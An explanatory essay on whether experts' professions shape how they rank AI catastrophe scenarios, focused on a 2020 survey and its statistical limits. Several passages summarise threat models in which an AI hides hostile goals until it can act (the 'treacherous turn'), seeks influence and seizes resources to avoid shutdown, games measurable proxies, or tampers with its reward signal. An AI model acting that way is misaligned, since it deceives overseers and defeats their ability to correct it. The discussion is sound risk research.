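# How professional occupation shapes which AI catastrophe scenarios experts rank as most serious

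## What are experts ranking, and which professions are compared?

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in different ways. Terrorists might use it to design a weapon, governments might go to war because it shifts the balance of power between them, or AI systems might pursue unintended goals when nobody can stop them any more. Researchers call each such route a risk scenario (or threat model), and several surveys have asked specialists which scenarios are the most serious. The answers matter to anyone with a limited budget for reducing the danger, because work that would stop a terrorist attack may do little against a system with the wrong goals.

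Some of the experts surveyed write code, some write policy papers, and some have spent their careers on nuclear deterrence. If people in these professions tend to rank different scenarios as most serious, a survey's ranking depends partly on whom the organisers invited. Testing for this requires knowing exactly what the experts ranked and who counts as a member of each profession.

No AI catastrophe on the scale these surveys ask about has happened, so researchers cannot calculate the odds from past cases. Instead, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements or probabilities from specialists. The simplest form is a single questionnaire, such as the one Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) sent to AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Because wording can affect answers, they gave random subsets of respondents differently worded versions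 of some questions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons, read the others' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. Some disagreements disappear once people realise that they had read a definition differently, and those that remain are more likely to be real. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The same warning applies to every probability that experts give for an AI catastrophe.

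### Five scenarios

The most relevant set of scenarios comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021), which describes an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. The survey included five scenarios, each taken from an earlier text, and an "other" option.

They called one scenario "Superintelligence", after the book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. Hostility here requires no malice. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, the only way to do that is to be helpful and earn money, so it behaves well, and it behaves better the smarter it gets. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the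 sponsor's brain would serve the goal more reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is. Bostrom calls the moment of change the treacherous turn. (Carlier and colleagues later thought the scenario's name a mistake, because the book describes many others.)

Two more scenarios come from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and both involve many AI systems spread through the economy. In one, systems learn to seek influence. Developers train an AI by trying out huge numbers of variations and keeping whatever performs well. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that a system that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well in training, because good performance is how it gets used and trusted. Such systems would make themselves useful for years. Then comes a shock, such as a serious cyberattack, during which humans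 could no longer recover if the automation failed. An automated company runs off with the money, and a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. Each failure pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, which causes more failures, until humans permanently lose control.

Christiano's other scenario is slower and has no obvious moment of disaster. AI systems are good at pursuing whatever people can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, reported crime is easier to count than actual crime, but a powerful system told to lower the reported figure can do so by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. If the same thing happens with company profits, investors' returns and the apparent success of legislation, people gradually lose control of society's direction, even as their measured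 wealth grows.

These three scenarios are all alignment failures, in which the catastrophe comes from AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. This is less obvious for the crime statistics than for the influence-seekers, because the system does exactly what the measure rewards, but the measure is a bad proxy for the reduction in crime its makers wanted. Christiano presents his two scenarios as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want.

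In the remaining two scenarios, humans do the harm on purpose. One is a war between humans that AI causes or makes much worse. This scenario draws on Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, whose *AI Governance* (2018) gives two mechanisms. Advanced AI could create a large advantage for whoever strikes first, or shift power so fast that a great power is tempted into a preventive war. It could also make a crisis escalate faster than humans can manage, which raises the risk of a war nobody chose. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example in which other countries expect the first state with militarily decisive AI to press its advantage, so they attack it before it can.

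Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm outside such a war. The scenario comes from Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He worried that AI would speed up the invention of enormously powerful technologies, which terrorists or authoritarians could then obtain. Examples would include a group that uses AI to invent and release a new bioweapon, or a dictatorship that uses AI to predict and crush dissent so well that nobody can ever remove it.

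The scenario categories overlap. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure of automated systems to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states. A defence analyst could call this scenario a war, while an alignment researcher would call it an alignment failure, even if they agreed on every event in it. Definitions of misuse also vary. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, uses "misuse risks" for existential dangers that arise from human decisions rather than autonomous AI. Its analysis includes autonomous drones and automated strategic command, which Carlier and colleagues would in many cases have classified as war.

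The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. The 2020 survey asked about existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Carlier and colleagues counted such an event as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if one had been built. Carlier and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had understood the definition that way. They also acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

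### Four meanings of "most serious"

A headline about what experts consider the most serious AI risk may be based on their answers to any of four questions: how likely the scenario is, how likely it is to have been the cause if an AI catastrophe has happened, how much harm it would do, or how worried they are about it.

Suppose one expert gives the answers below, which use invented numbers. An "incident" is an event that does serious harm within twenty years, and a "catastrophe" is an incident that kills more than a million people. For simplicity, at most one catastrophe can occur.

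| Scenario | Chance of an incident | Chance of a catastrophe | Share of all catastrophes | Deaths if a catastrophe happens | Worry (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40% | 1% | 17% | 3 million | 9 |
| AI-related war | 10% | 3% | 50% | 200 million | 5 |
| Alignment failure | 5% | 2% | 33% | 4 billion | 7 |

This expert ranks misuse, war and alignment failure differently depending on the question, even though their beliefs stay the same. Asked which kind of incident is most likely, they answer misuse, then war, then alignment failure. Asked which scenario would be to blame if a catastrophe had happened, they answer war, then alignment failure, then misuse. They rank alignment failure as most severe, followed by war and then misuse. They worry most about misuse, then alignment failure, then war, perhaps because small cases of misuse are already in the news and they trust governments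 to de-escalate before a war.

The column of shares gives conditional probabilities, the kind of figure that respondents to the 2020 survey were asked to estimate. Each entry is the chance of a catastrophe by that route divided by the total chance of a catastrophe, here 6%, so the entry for war is 3% divided by 6%, or 50%. Dividing every entry by the same total doesn't change their order. The order differs from that of the first column only because most incidents of misuse stay small, while a large proportion of the incidents of war or alignment failure do not.

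The division discards the total, so an expert who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.06% and one who puts it at 60% can give identical shares. Because the shares must add up to 100%, lowering the probability of one scenario also raises the shares of the others. If the expert in the table came to believe that alignment was nearly solved, and cut that 2% to 0.2%, the share for war would jump from 50% to about 71%, even though the expert's estimate of the chance of war had not changed. So when a policy researcher gives war a larger share than an engineer does, the policy researcher may think war is more likely, or may just think the other scenarios are less likely.

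Severity ratings depend on the scale used. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisational damage to things like democratic norms. They concede that harms at the same level may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An event can also reach the top of this scale and still fall far short of the extinction or permanent loss that the 2020 survey covered. Because the experts spread probabilities over the levels, the average severity score also partly reflects likelihood.

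Worry is the least precise of the four. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, and a respondent can answer "extreme" because a scenario looks disastrous, likely, or both. Worry may also reflect how neglected the problem is or how soon it might arrive. Worry ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what people want done, but they don't reliably show what people expect to happen.

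Professional risk managers usually don't rely on any one of these four alone. The international standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. In the invented example, alignment failure then ranks first with 80 million expected deaths (2% of 4 billion), followed by war with 6 million and misuse with 30,000. This ordering depends heavily on the 4 billion figure, for which the expert has the least evidence.

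### The professions

Comparisons between professions usually involve some version of four groups.

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Dafoe distinguishes AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how AI is built, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Karnofsky describes a typical safety problem, in which a sufficiently capable system that learns by maximising a reward signal might find that it can tamper with its own reward sensor and make it report the maximum for ever, provided nobody switches the system off. Technical safety researchers look for training methods that rule this out.

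General machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and most do not work on catastrophe. Grace and colleagues could invite anyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. These respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape where AI goes. Safety researchers are also technical, but Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the organisations working on AI risk had fairly little overlap with people experienced in mainstream machine learning.

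Policy and governance researchers study laws, institutions, companies and relations between states. Security specialists come from defence, nuclear strategy, biological weapons or cyber security, and many worked on those subjects before turning to AI. Davis (2019), for instance, wrote about AI and military stability while a fellow at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and a research professor at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) approached military AI through Cold War arms control, such as the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

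Each of these labels covers people who would struggle to do one another's jobs. Governance probably covers the widest range. Dafoe's agenda for the field includes measuring and forecasting AI progress, which takes technical knowledge, as well as surveillance, inequality, public opinion, arms races and the verification of treaties. Someone who models computing trends and someone who studies nuclear crises would both tick "governance", though the second has more in common with a security specialist than with the first. Security is also a broad label, since a virologist who screens orders for synthetic DNA and an analyst who takes malware apart have little in common.

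An expert's employer is also a poor guide to their profession. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Dafoe's governance centre was part of the same institute, so a survey that sorted people by affiliation would have grouped Bostrom, a philosopher of superintelligence, with Dafoe, a scholar of great-power war. Loose labels make professions even harder to identify. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described respondents to the 2020 survey as people working in "government/policy" and in "tech", which suggests civil servants and software engineers, but the organisers had invited researchers in AI safety and governance, who had already chosen to spend their careers on the dangers of AI.

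## What did the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers find?

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 of them (56%) replied. This was about two months after the release of GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT, so the answers show what a small research community believed before most people had used a language model.

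The organisers wanted to know which scenarios these researchers thought most likely. Critics had attacked the original superintelligence story, and people had proposed several alternatives, mostly in blog posts that had received little scrutiny. In June 2021 the organisers published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where many people in the field discuss their work. The summary does not break down the results by profession. The claim that policy people and technical people ranked the scenarios differently comes from a single blog post about a longer, unpublished version.

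### Who took part

The summary lists twelve organisations whose staff received the survey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Montreal institute Mila are mainly technical. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Partnership on AI work mostly on policy. The other seven are harder to classify as technical or policy: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI Impacts and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Some independent researchers also received invitations.

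OpenAI and DeepMind were not on the list. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who ran a separate survey of AI risk researchers, compared the two surveys' invitations in a discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He concluded that the 2020 survey had reached fewer AI researchers than his own, and guessed that it had reached more people who had thought hard about AI catastrophe but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

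Only 43 of the 75 respondents named an employer, and one of those worked at MIRI. In Bensinger's survey, the five MIRI respondents gave an average probability of 80% to a disastrous future caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Respondents from the other named organisations averaged about 28%. A few replies from one institute could therefore change what technical people appear to believe.

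### What they were asked

Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divide the probability among the five scenarios and "other". The organisers told them not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

The organisers tested drafts of the survey in about ten calls, in which a volunteer filled it in while thinking aloud. They also gave respondents lists of percentages to choose from instead of a blank box, because people reason poorly about very small probabilities.

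In a separate question, respondents estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, and for the next fifty years they were 5% and 12%. Answers to the overall question ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Bensinger noticed that this question offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which he thought made low answers look more normal. Scenarios can be compared without the overall estimate, but it helps in judging how large a difference in their shares is in absolute terms.

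### Little agreement on any scenario

The median share for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other", because a few people gave very large shares.

Those averages are similar because respondents favoured different scenarios, not because most of them thought the scenarios about equally likely. Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

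The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points depending on the option. Superintelligence was at the narrow end, with a range from 5% to 20%, but answers still differed from the mean by 13 points on average. That is almost half the roughly 28 points that Carlier and colleagues calculated for complete polarisation, in which respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option.

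The respondents weren't confident in their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

The median respondent gave the three alignment failures a total of 50%, although none of the three had a median above 12.5%. The median of the totals can exceed the sum of the medians when people favor different scenarios. If three people each give 40% to a different alignment scenario and 5% to each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 5%, but everyone's total is 50%. Something like this probably happened in the survey, with many researchers agreeing that alignment failure accounted for about half the danger but disagreeing about what form it would take.

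Most respondents (69%) also said they had lowered their estimate for the classic superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The organisers pointed out that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less convincing in itself, since some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

The large share for "other" complicates comparisons between professions. Respondents could describe the scenarios they meant, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. If governance researchers used "other" for unusual political catastrophes and technical researchers used it for unusual alignment failures, comparing the five named scenarios would miss part of the difference between the two groups.

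### The split by profession

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, had access to the longer version when he wrote *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* in 2021. He described "a slight tendency" for people to be more concerned about scenarios related to their own field. Those in government or policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while those in tech were more concerned about "failing to solve hard optimization problems", presumably meaning the alignment failures. He found the graphs hard to read, but estimated the difference at around 10% versus 15%, which he thought was fairly big in relative terms and small in absolute terms.

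The only public evidence for the finding is those two sentences in Alexander's post. He doesn't say how many people were in each group, how the organisers sorted them, which scenarios the 10% and 15% refer to, or whether the figures are medians or means. The difference between median and mean matters because, for the sample as a whole, the mean for a typical scenario was about five points above its median. Alexander also doesn't mention a statistical test, and with so few respondents a gap of this size could be chance.

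The two halves of the finding may also reflect a single difference, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose technical researchers gave 10% each to war and misuse, 20% to "other" and 60% to alignment failure. If policy researchers gave 15% each to war and misuse and the same 20% to "other", they would have only 50% left for alignment failure. Policy researchers would then lean towards war and misuse and technical researchers towards alignment failure, but both would still consider alignment failure the most likely cause by a wide margin.

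The difference is even smaller in absolute terms. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, the survey's median, raising the share for war from 10% to 15% raises the probability of a catastrophic AI-related war from 1% to 1.5%. Given the stakes, preventing that increase could still be worth a lot of money, but two people whose estimates differ by half a percentage point would have trouble noticing it in conversation.

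The organisers' method of analysis is another reason for caution. They didn't preregister the survey by writing down their hypotheses and methods before seeing any answers. Clarke later admitted that he had mostly relied on staring at the results and hoping that something interesting would emerge. Comparing respondents this way by profession, experience, employer and so on is likely to turn up a few patterns that would not appear again in a second survey. Alexander doesn't say in his post whether the organisers had expected a split by profession.

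The full results could settle several of these questions, but as of October 2026 they do not appear to be public. One of the organisers wrote in a comment on Bensinger's survey that they would be out that week. The organisers then published the abbreviated summary, which offered the full version to people who asked for it and explained what they wanted it for. Clarke was still answering readers' questions about the survey in 2023. Outsiders can't simply ask for the data and redo the comparison, because respondents had been promised that only the three organisers would see the raw answers. The organisers came to regret that promise when they wanted help with the analysis.

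*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which covers a survey of 111 AI experts, still describes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

### Problems with the categories

Several respondents complained that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The organisers had expected this and had trouble fixing it. During testing, one volunteer would suggest changing how the scenarios excluded one another, and the next would suggest changing it back.

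The final descriptions used exclusions to limit overlap between scenarios. They left out of the measurable-goals scenario any case in which superintelligence or influence-seeking systems also caused a catastrophe. They also separated misuse from war. If a government released an AI-designed pathogen in peacetime, that counted as misuse, but if it released the same pathogen in a war that AI had caused, that counted as war. A respondent who forgot this exclusion could easily move several percentage points from one to the other. That mistake could affect a comparison of war with misuse, but it wouldn't affect a comparison of alignment failure with the two combined.

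A harder problem is that one disaster can lead to another. Two years after the survey, Clarke (2022) tried to sort the dangers again in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (existential risk), and this time he listed conflict in two places. A war might itself cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, or it might be a risk factor that erodes trust and cooperation between countries and leaves humanity less able to deal with something else. He called the boundary between a source of risk and a risk factor fuzzy.

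A limited war over Taiwan could end all cooperation on AI safety, and ten years later a hastily built system could take control. The 2020 survey counted a catastrophe as war only if deliberate human actions were its proximate cause, so strictly this would be an alignment failure. But a governance researcher who thinks the war caused the catastrophe might well classify it as war, while an alignment researcher who thinks the system would have failed anyway would not. The survey would record their disagreement about causes as a disagreement about which scenario is likely.

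The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" also caused confusion, because it could include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. One commenter criticised the question for conflating the dangers of too much AI with those of too little. The organisers defended combining the two, arguing that different decisions about AI would have avoided the catastrophe in both cases, but agreed that they should have explained this in the instructions.

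Schuett guessed that few participants had thought of such cases and that they probably hadn't distorted the results much, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them. Strictly, a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI belongs under "other", because the survey's war scenario covered only catastrophes for which developments in AI were necessary. Researchers who work on nuclear policy may be the most likely to have thought of such a war, and some may have put it under war anyway. Schuett advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and treat them only as signposts.

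Bensinger asked the organisers whether respondents who gave a high probability to one scenario also tended to give a high probability to another. Clarke posted the correlation coefficients and concluded that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios. A coefficient of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between the probabilities given to two scenarios, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. If researchers had formed a policy camp and a technical camp, those who gave war a higher probability should also have given misuse a higher probability.

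The weak correlations are evidence against two sharply divided camps, but they can't rule out a slight difference between groups. Suppose half the respondents work in policy and give five points more than the others to both war and misuse, and answers to each have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group's average is then 2.5 points from the overall average, which adds only 2.5² / 15², or about 0.03, to the correlation between war and misuse. That is too small to detect in a sample of 75. A gap of 20 points would add about 0.44, which would be easy to detect.

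Shares that must add up to 100% tend to be negatively correlated. If six options all vary by the same amount, the average correlation between pairs must be −0.2. So even if two scenarios appealed to the same people, their correlation could be close to zero.

### The one-hour rule

Clarke warned that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not been told to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. The rule sensibly excluded uninformed guesses, but it makes professions difficult to compare because people in different professions have spent time thinking about different scenarios.

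According to the organisers, almost all the scenarios other than superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years. Christiano's two scenarios were seventeen months old and came from an essay for people interested in alignment. More governance researchers than technical researchers had probably spent less than an hour thinking about them, and the reverse was probably true of Dafoe's mechanisms for war.

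The effect of skipping a scenario depends on what respondents did with the probability they would have given it. The table uses invented numbers to show two researchers with identical beliefs. The technical researcher answers for every scenario. The governance researcher skips both of Christiano's and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

| Scenario | Technical researcher | Governance researcher |
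|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 20% | 31% |
| Influence-seeking systems | 20% | skipped |
| Measurable goals | 15% | skipped |
| AI-related war | 10% | 15% |
| Misuse | 10% | 15% |
| Other | 25% | 38% |

The governance researcher appears more worried about war and misuse, by exactly the amount Alexander described, even though the two researchers agree about everything. I chose the numbers to produce that match, so the match isn't evidence that this happened, but none of the numbers are extreme.

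The rule could also hide a real difference between the groups. People usually spend an hour on a scenario because it is part of their job or because they take it seriously. Suppose five of ten technical researchers have thought hard about war and give it 15%, while the other five would have given it 5% but skip it because of the rule. The group's recorded average is then 15%, although its true average is 10%. If every governance researcher answers and also gives 15%, the results show no difference between the groups, although the real gap is five points.

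Clarke later passed on a warning not to set the bar for expertise too high in similar surveys, because people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously. The organisers' summary doesn't say how many people answered for each scenario, let alone how many in each profession, so readers can't tell whether the rule made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

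## How is an effect of occupation measured, and could the 2020 survey show one?

An occupational effect is a difference in rankings between professions that remains after researchers account for other differences between the respondents. Suppose the "10% vs. 15%" in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* means that policy researchers gave war five percentage points more than technical researchers did. Their work might explain the gap, but so might their age or nationality, the wording of the question, or chance in who replied. Measuring an occupational effect is mostly a matter of ruling out such alternatives, and a single survey of 75 people can't rule out many.

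### Sorting the respondents

Researchers first have to assign each person to a profession, which they can do by employer, job title, training or daily work. These criteria can conflict. A physicist might have spent five years training language models at a company and now work at a Washington think tank, where she estimates how many chips a country would need to build a dangerous system. She is a policy researcher if classified by employer, but a technical one if classified by training. Her title, "senior fellow", could fit either group. Her daily work is technical, but she does it to answer a policy question.

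Employer is the easiest measure of occupation to use because outsiders can look it up. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini used it to classify 169 experts as academic, private-sector or public-sector. The experts had estimated the future costs of five energy technologies. This division makes sense for nuclear power, where people at a firm that builds reactors know different things from people at a university that studies them. It works less well in AI safety, where colleagues at one institute may do very different jobs. Many respondents to the 2020 survey also didn't name an employer.

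Training has the advantage that it usually comes before the career. But using it to measure occupation changes the question, since a difference between people with computer science degrees and people with politics degrees may have existed before any of them started work. Daily work is closest to what most people mean by occupation. A survey could ask respondents, for example, what share of their working hours in the last year went to building and testing AI systems, and what share went to studying laws, institutions and states. The physicist could then count as 70% technical instead of being assigned to a single group.

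Putting people in the wrong occupational group usually makes the gap between groups look smaller. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, a true gap of 5 points shows up as 3, because each group's average has moved a fifth of the way towards the other's. Dropping everyone with a mixed career avoids this, but it leaves only people who have never changed fields, and they may hold their profession's typical views more strongly than most. Researchers should apply whatever rule they choose before looking at the answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to classify a doubtful case as a policy person because that person fears war.

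Sorting participants by area of expertise can also make ratings of different risks harder to compare. In the 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, participants chose their own areas of expertise and, for most questions, rated only the risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This kept out uninformed guesses, but the average ratings of any two risks come from partly different groups of people.

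### Choosing an outcome and a fair comparison

The next choice is which summary of the answers to compare. Suppose three technical researchers give war 5%, 10% and 15%, and three policy researchers give it 5%, 5% and 35%. The policy researchers have the higher mean (15% against 10%), but the technical researchers have the higher median (10% against 5%). If the 35% is that person's largest share, one policy researcher in three ranks war as the most likely scenario, and probably none of the technical researchers do. Each summary is reasonable, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the data can choose which group appears to give war more weight.

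Counting only first choices also ignores most of what respondents said. A survey would need about 680 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 10% of one profession naming war first and 15% of the other. Comparing the groups' average probabilities would take far fewer people.

The next step is to adjust for other differences between the professions, such as where people live. Suppose people in Washington give war 15% and people in San Francisco give it 10%, whatever their job. If 80% of policy researchers and 20% of technical researchers live in Washington, and the rest live in San Francisco, the policy group averages 14% and the technical group 11%. A survey would show a three-point gap between the professions even though profession made no difference. Comparing policy and technical researchers within each city would remove the gap.

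Age, seniority and years in the field could mislead in the same way. People who joined the field when nearly every discussion was about superintelligence may still give it a larger share. If technical researchers joined earlier on average, the survey would then show a technical preference for that scenario. Researchers usually address this with regression, which estimates the difference between professions while holding the other characteristics constant. This works only if the professions overlap in those characteristics. If every policy researcher lived in Washington and no technical researcher did, no statistical method could separate the effect of the city from the effect of the job.

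It is harder to decide whether to adjust for community membership. Many AI safety researchers belong to a community that reads the same forums and shares many assumptions. Some belonged before they chose a career, so membership may explain both their career and their views, and analysts should adjust for it. Others joined because of their job, so membership is one of the ways the job changed their views, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect being measured. Familiarity with AI safety raises the same problem, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that earlier surveys had not measured it. The best a single survey can do is ask when people joined and report the gap between occupations with and without these adjustments.

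A sample of 75 can't support much adjustment. Two professions, three age bands, three regions and a yes-or-no question about community membership make 36 combinations, with about two people in each on average. Regression can still produce an estimate by assuming, for instance, that being older has the same effect in both professions, but that assumption is hard to check with so few people in each combination.

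Nemet and colleagues had more data, since they pooled 16 studies and most experts gave several estimates. They adjusted for the technology, the expert's region, the assumed level of research funding and whether the interview took place in person. Academics' ranges of uncertainty were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. In-person interviews had a larger effect, widening the ranges by 33%. Anadon, Liu and colleagues similarly found that affiliation and nationality had less significant effects than the interview method among 66 solar power experts.

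The effect of affiliation also depended on the subject. Academics had more optimistic best-case cost estimates than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic ones for biofuels. Energy costs are very different from AI catastrophe, but the result suggests that a "policy effect" might also vary by scenario, existing for war, for example, but not for misuse.

### Could 75 answers show a five-point gap?

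The organisers of the 2020 survey have not published what an outsider needs to calculate the role of chance, so the following inputs are assumptions:

- 40 technical researchers and 35 policy researchers;
- a standard deviation of 18 points within each group;
- a gap of 5 points between the group averages.

The standard deviation is a guess, but the survey's summary helps narrow the range. It reports that answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 points on average, depending on the scenario. For a bell-shaped distribution, that implies standard deviations between about 11 and 23.

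The standard error of the gap measures how much it would typically vary if the organisers repeated the survey with new people of the same kinds. It is 18 × √(1/40 + 1/35), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about −3 to 13. The data would be compatible with policy researchers giving war 13 points more than technical researchers, with no difference, or with a small difference in the other direction. If the professions agreed, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would still appear about 23% of the time.

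A survey has 80% power for a gap of a given size if it would detect that gap four times out of five. For 80% power, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / 5², or about 200 people. The 2020 survey invited only 135 people in total, so it would have fallen well short even if everyone had replied.

| Assumptions | Standard error | 95% interval for a 5-point gap | Needed per group for 80% power |
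|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 40 and 35, standard deviation 18 | 4.2 | −3 to 13 | about 200 |
| Groups of 40 and 35, standard deviation 12 | 2.8 | −0.4 to 10.4 | about 90 |
| Groups of 23 and 20, standard deviation 18 | 5.5 | −6 to 16 | about 200 |

The third row shows what happens if the organisers could only classify the 43 people who named an employer.

With the original assumptions, the survey had about a 22% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. It could have reliably detected only a very large gap, of 12 points or more. Statistically significant gaps in small surveys also tend to be larger than the true gap. Here an observed gap would have to exceed 8 points to be significant, so if the true gap was 5, any significant result would have overstated it by more than 60%.

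The 75 respondents were more than half of the 135 people invited. If the question is only about those 135, and the ones who replied were a random selection of them, there is less room for chance and the interval shrinks to between about −0.5 and 10.5, which still includes zero. A claim about policy people and technical people in general requires the wider interval.

These calculations also assume that the group averages roughly follow a normal distribution, and a few extreme answers can make that assumption inaccurate. At least one respondent gave war 70%. If one of 35 policy researchers gave that answer instead of 10%, the group's average would rise by 1.7 points, a third of the supposed gap. A permutation test relies less on the shape of the distribution. Researchers shuffle the labels "policy" and "technical" among the 75 answers thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels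 produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This makes the result more trustworthy, though the small sample still limits it.

The survey also had six options to test. If the professions agreed about everything and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by six, so each test has to reach the 0.8% level. That raises the number of respondents needed to about 315 per group.

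Other fields routinely correct for running many tests. When Saeri and colleagues tested whether mitigations would reduce the severity of each of their 24 risks, they used the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. In *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, Greenacre and Erb (2026) ran 98 tests on how people spend their day and used a more lenient method, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among positive results. This lowered their significance threshold from 5% to 2%.

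A better solution is to test fewer hypotheses. Researchers could write down just one in advance, such as that policy researchers give a larger combined share to war and misuse.

### Shares that must add up to 100%

The six tests also aren't separate pieces of evidence, since anyone who knows five of the gaps can work out the sixth.

Take two groups with the following invented beliefs. Technical researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, made up of 1% from war, 1% from misuse, 6% from alignment failure and 2% from other causes. Policy researchers agree about everything except alignment failure, which they think is half as likely, at 3%. Their total is 7%. A survey that asks only for shares would record this:

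| | Technical researchers | Policy researchers |
|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 14% |
| Misuse | 10% | 14% |
| Alignment failure | 60% | 43% |
| Other | 20% | 29% |
| Log-ratio of war to misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of war to other | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log-ratio of war to alignment failure | −1.79 | −1.10 |

Every share differs, although the groups disagree about only one scenario.

The last three rows use a method that the statistician John Aitchison developed in the 1980s for data of this kind, called compositional data. It compares the logarithms of the ratios between shares rather than the shares themselves. Technical researchers give war a sixth of the share they give alignment failure, and the natural logarithm of 1/6 is −1.79. For policy researchers the ratio is 1/3, and its logarithm is −1.10. The difference is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so policy researchers give war twice as much weight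 relative to alignment failure as technical researchers do. The ratios that leave out alignment failure are the same in both groups, so the groups differ only in how much weight they give alignment failure relative to the other scenarios.

The logarithm makes the comparison symmetrical. Doubling or halving a ratio changes the log-ratio by the same amount in opposite directions, so it doesn't matter which scenario is the numerator.

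Researchers disagree about whether they have to use ratios. Greenacre and Erb argue that they don't if the list of options is complete, as it is for the 24 hours of a day. People who sleep more have less time for everything else, and Greenacre and Erb consider the resulting negative correlations meaningful. They would regress each share on the characteristics of interest, and they prove that the predicted shares still add up to 100%. The 2020 survey's list also looks complete because it includes an "other" option. So it would be legitimate to report that policy researchers gave war 14% and technical researchers 10%, as long as nobody concluded that they disagreed about war.

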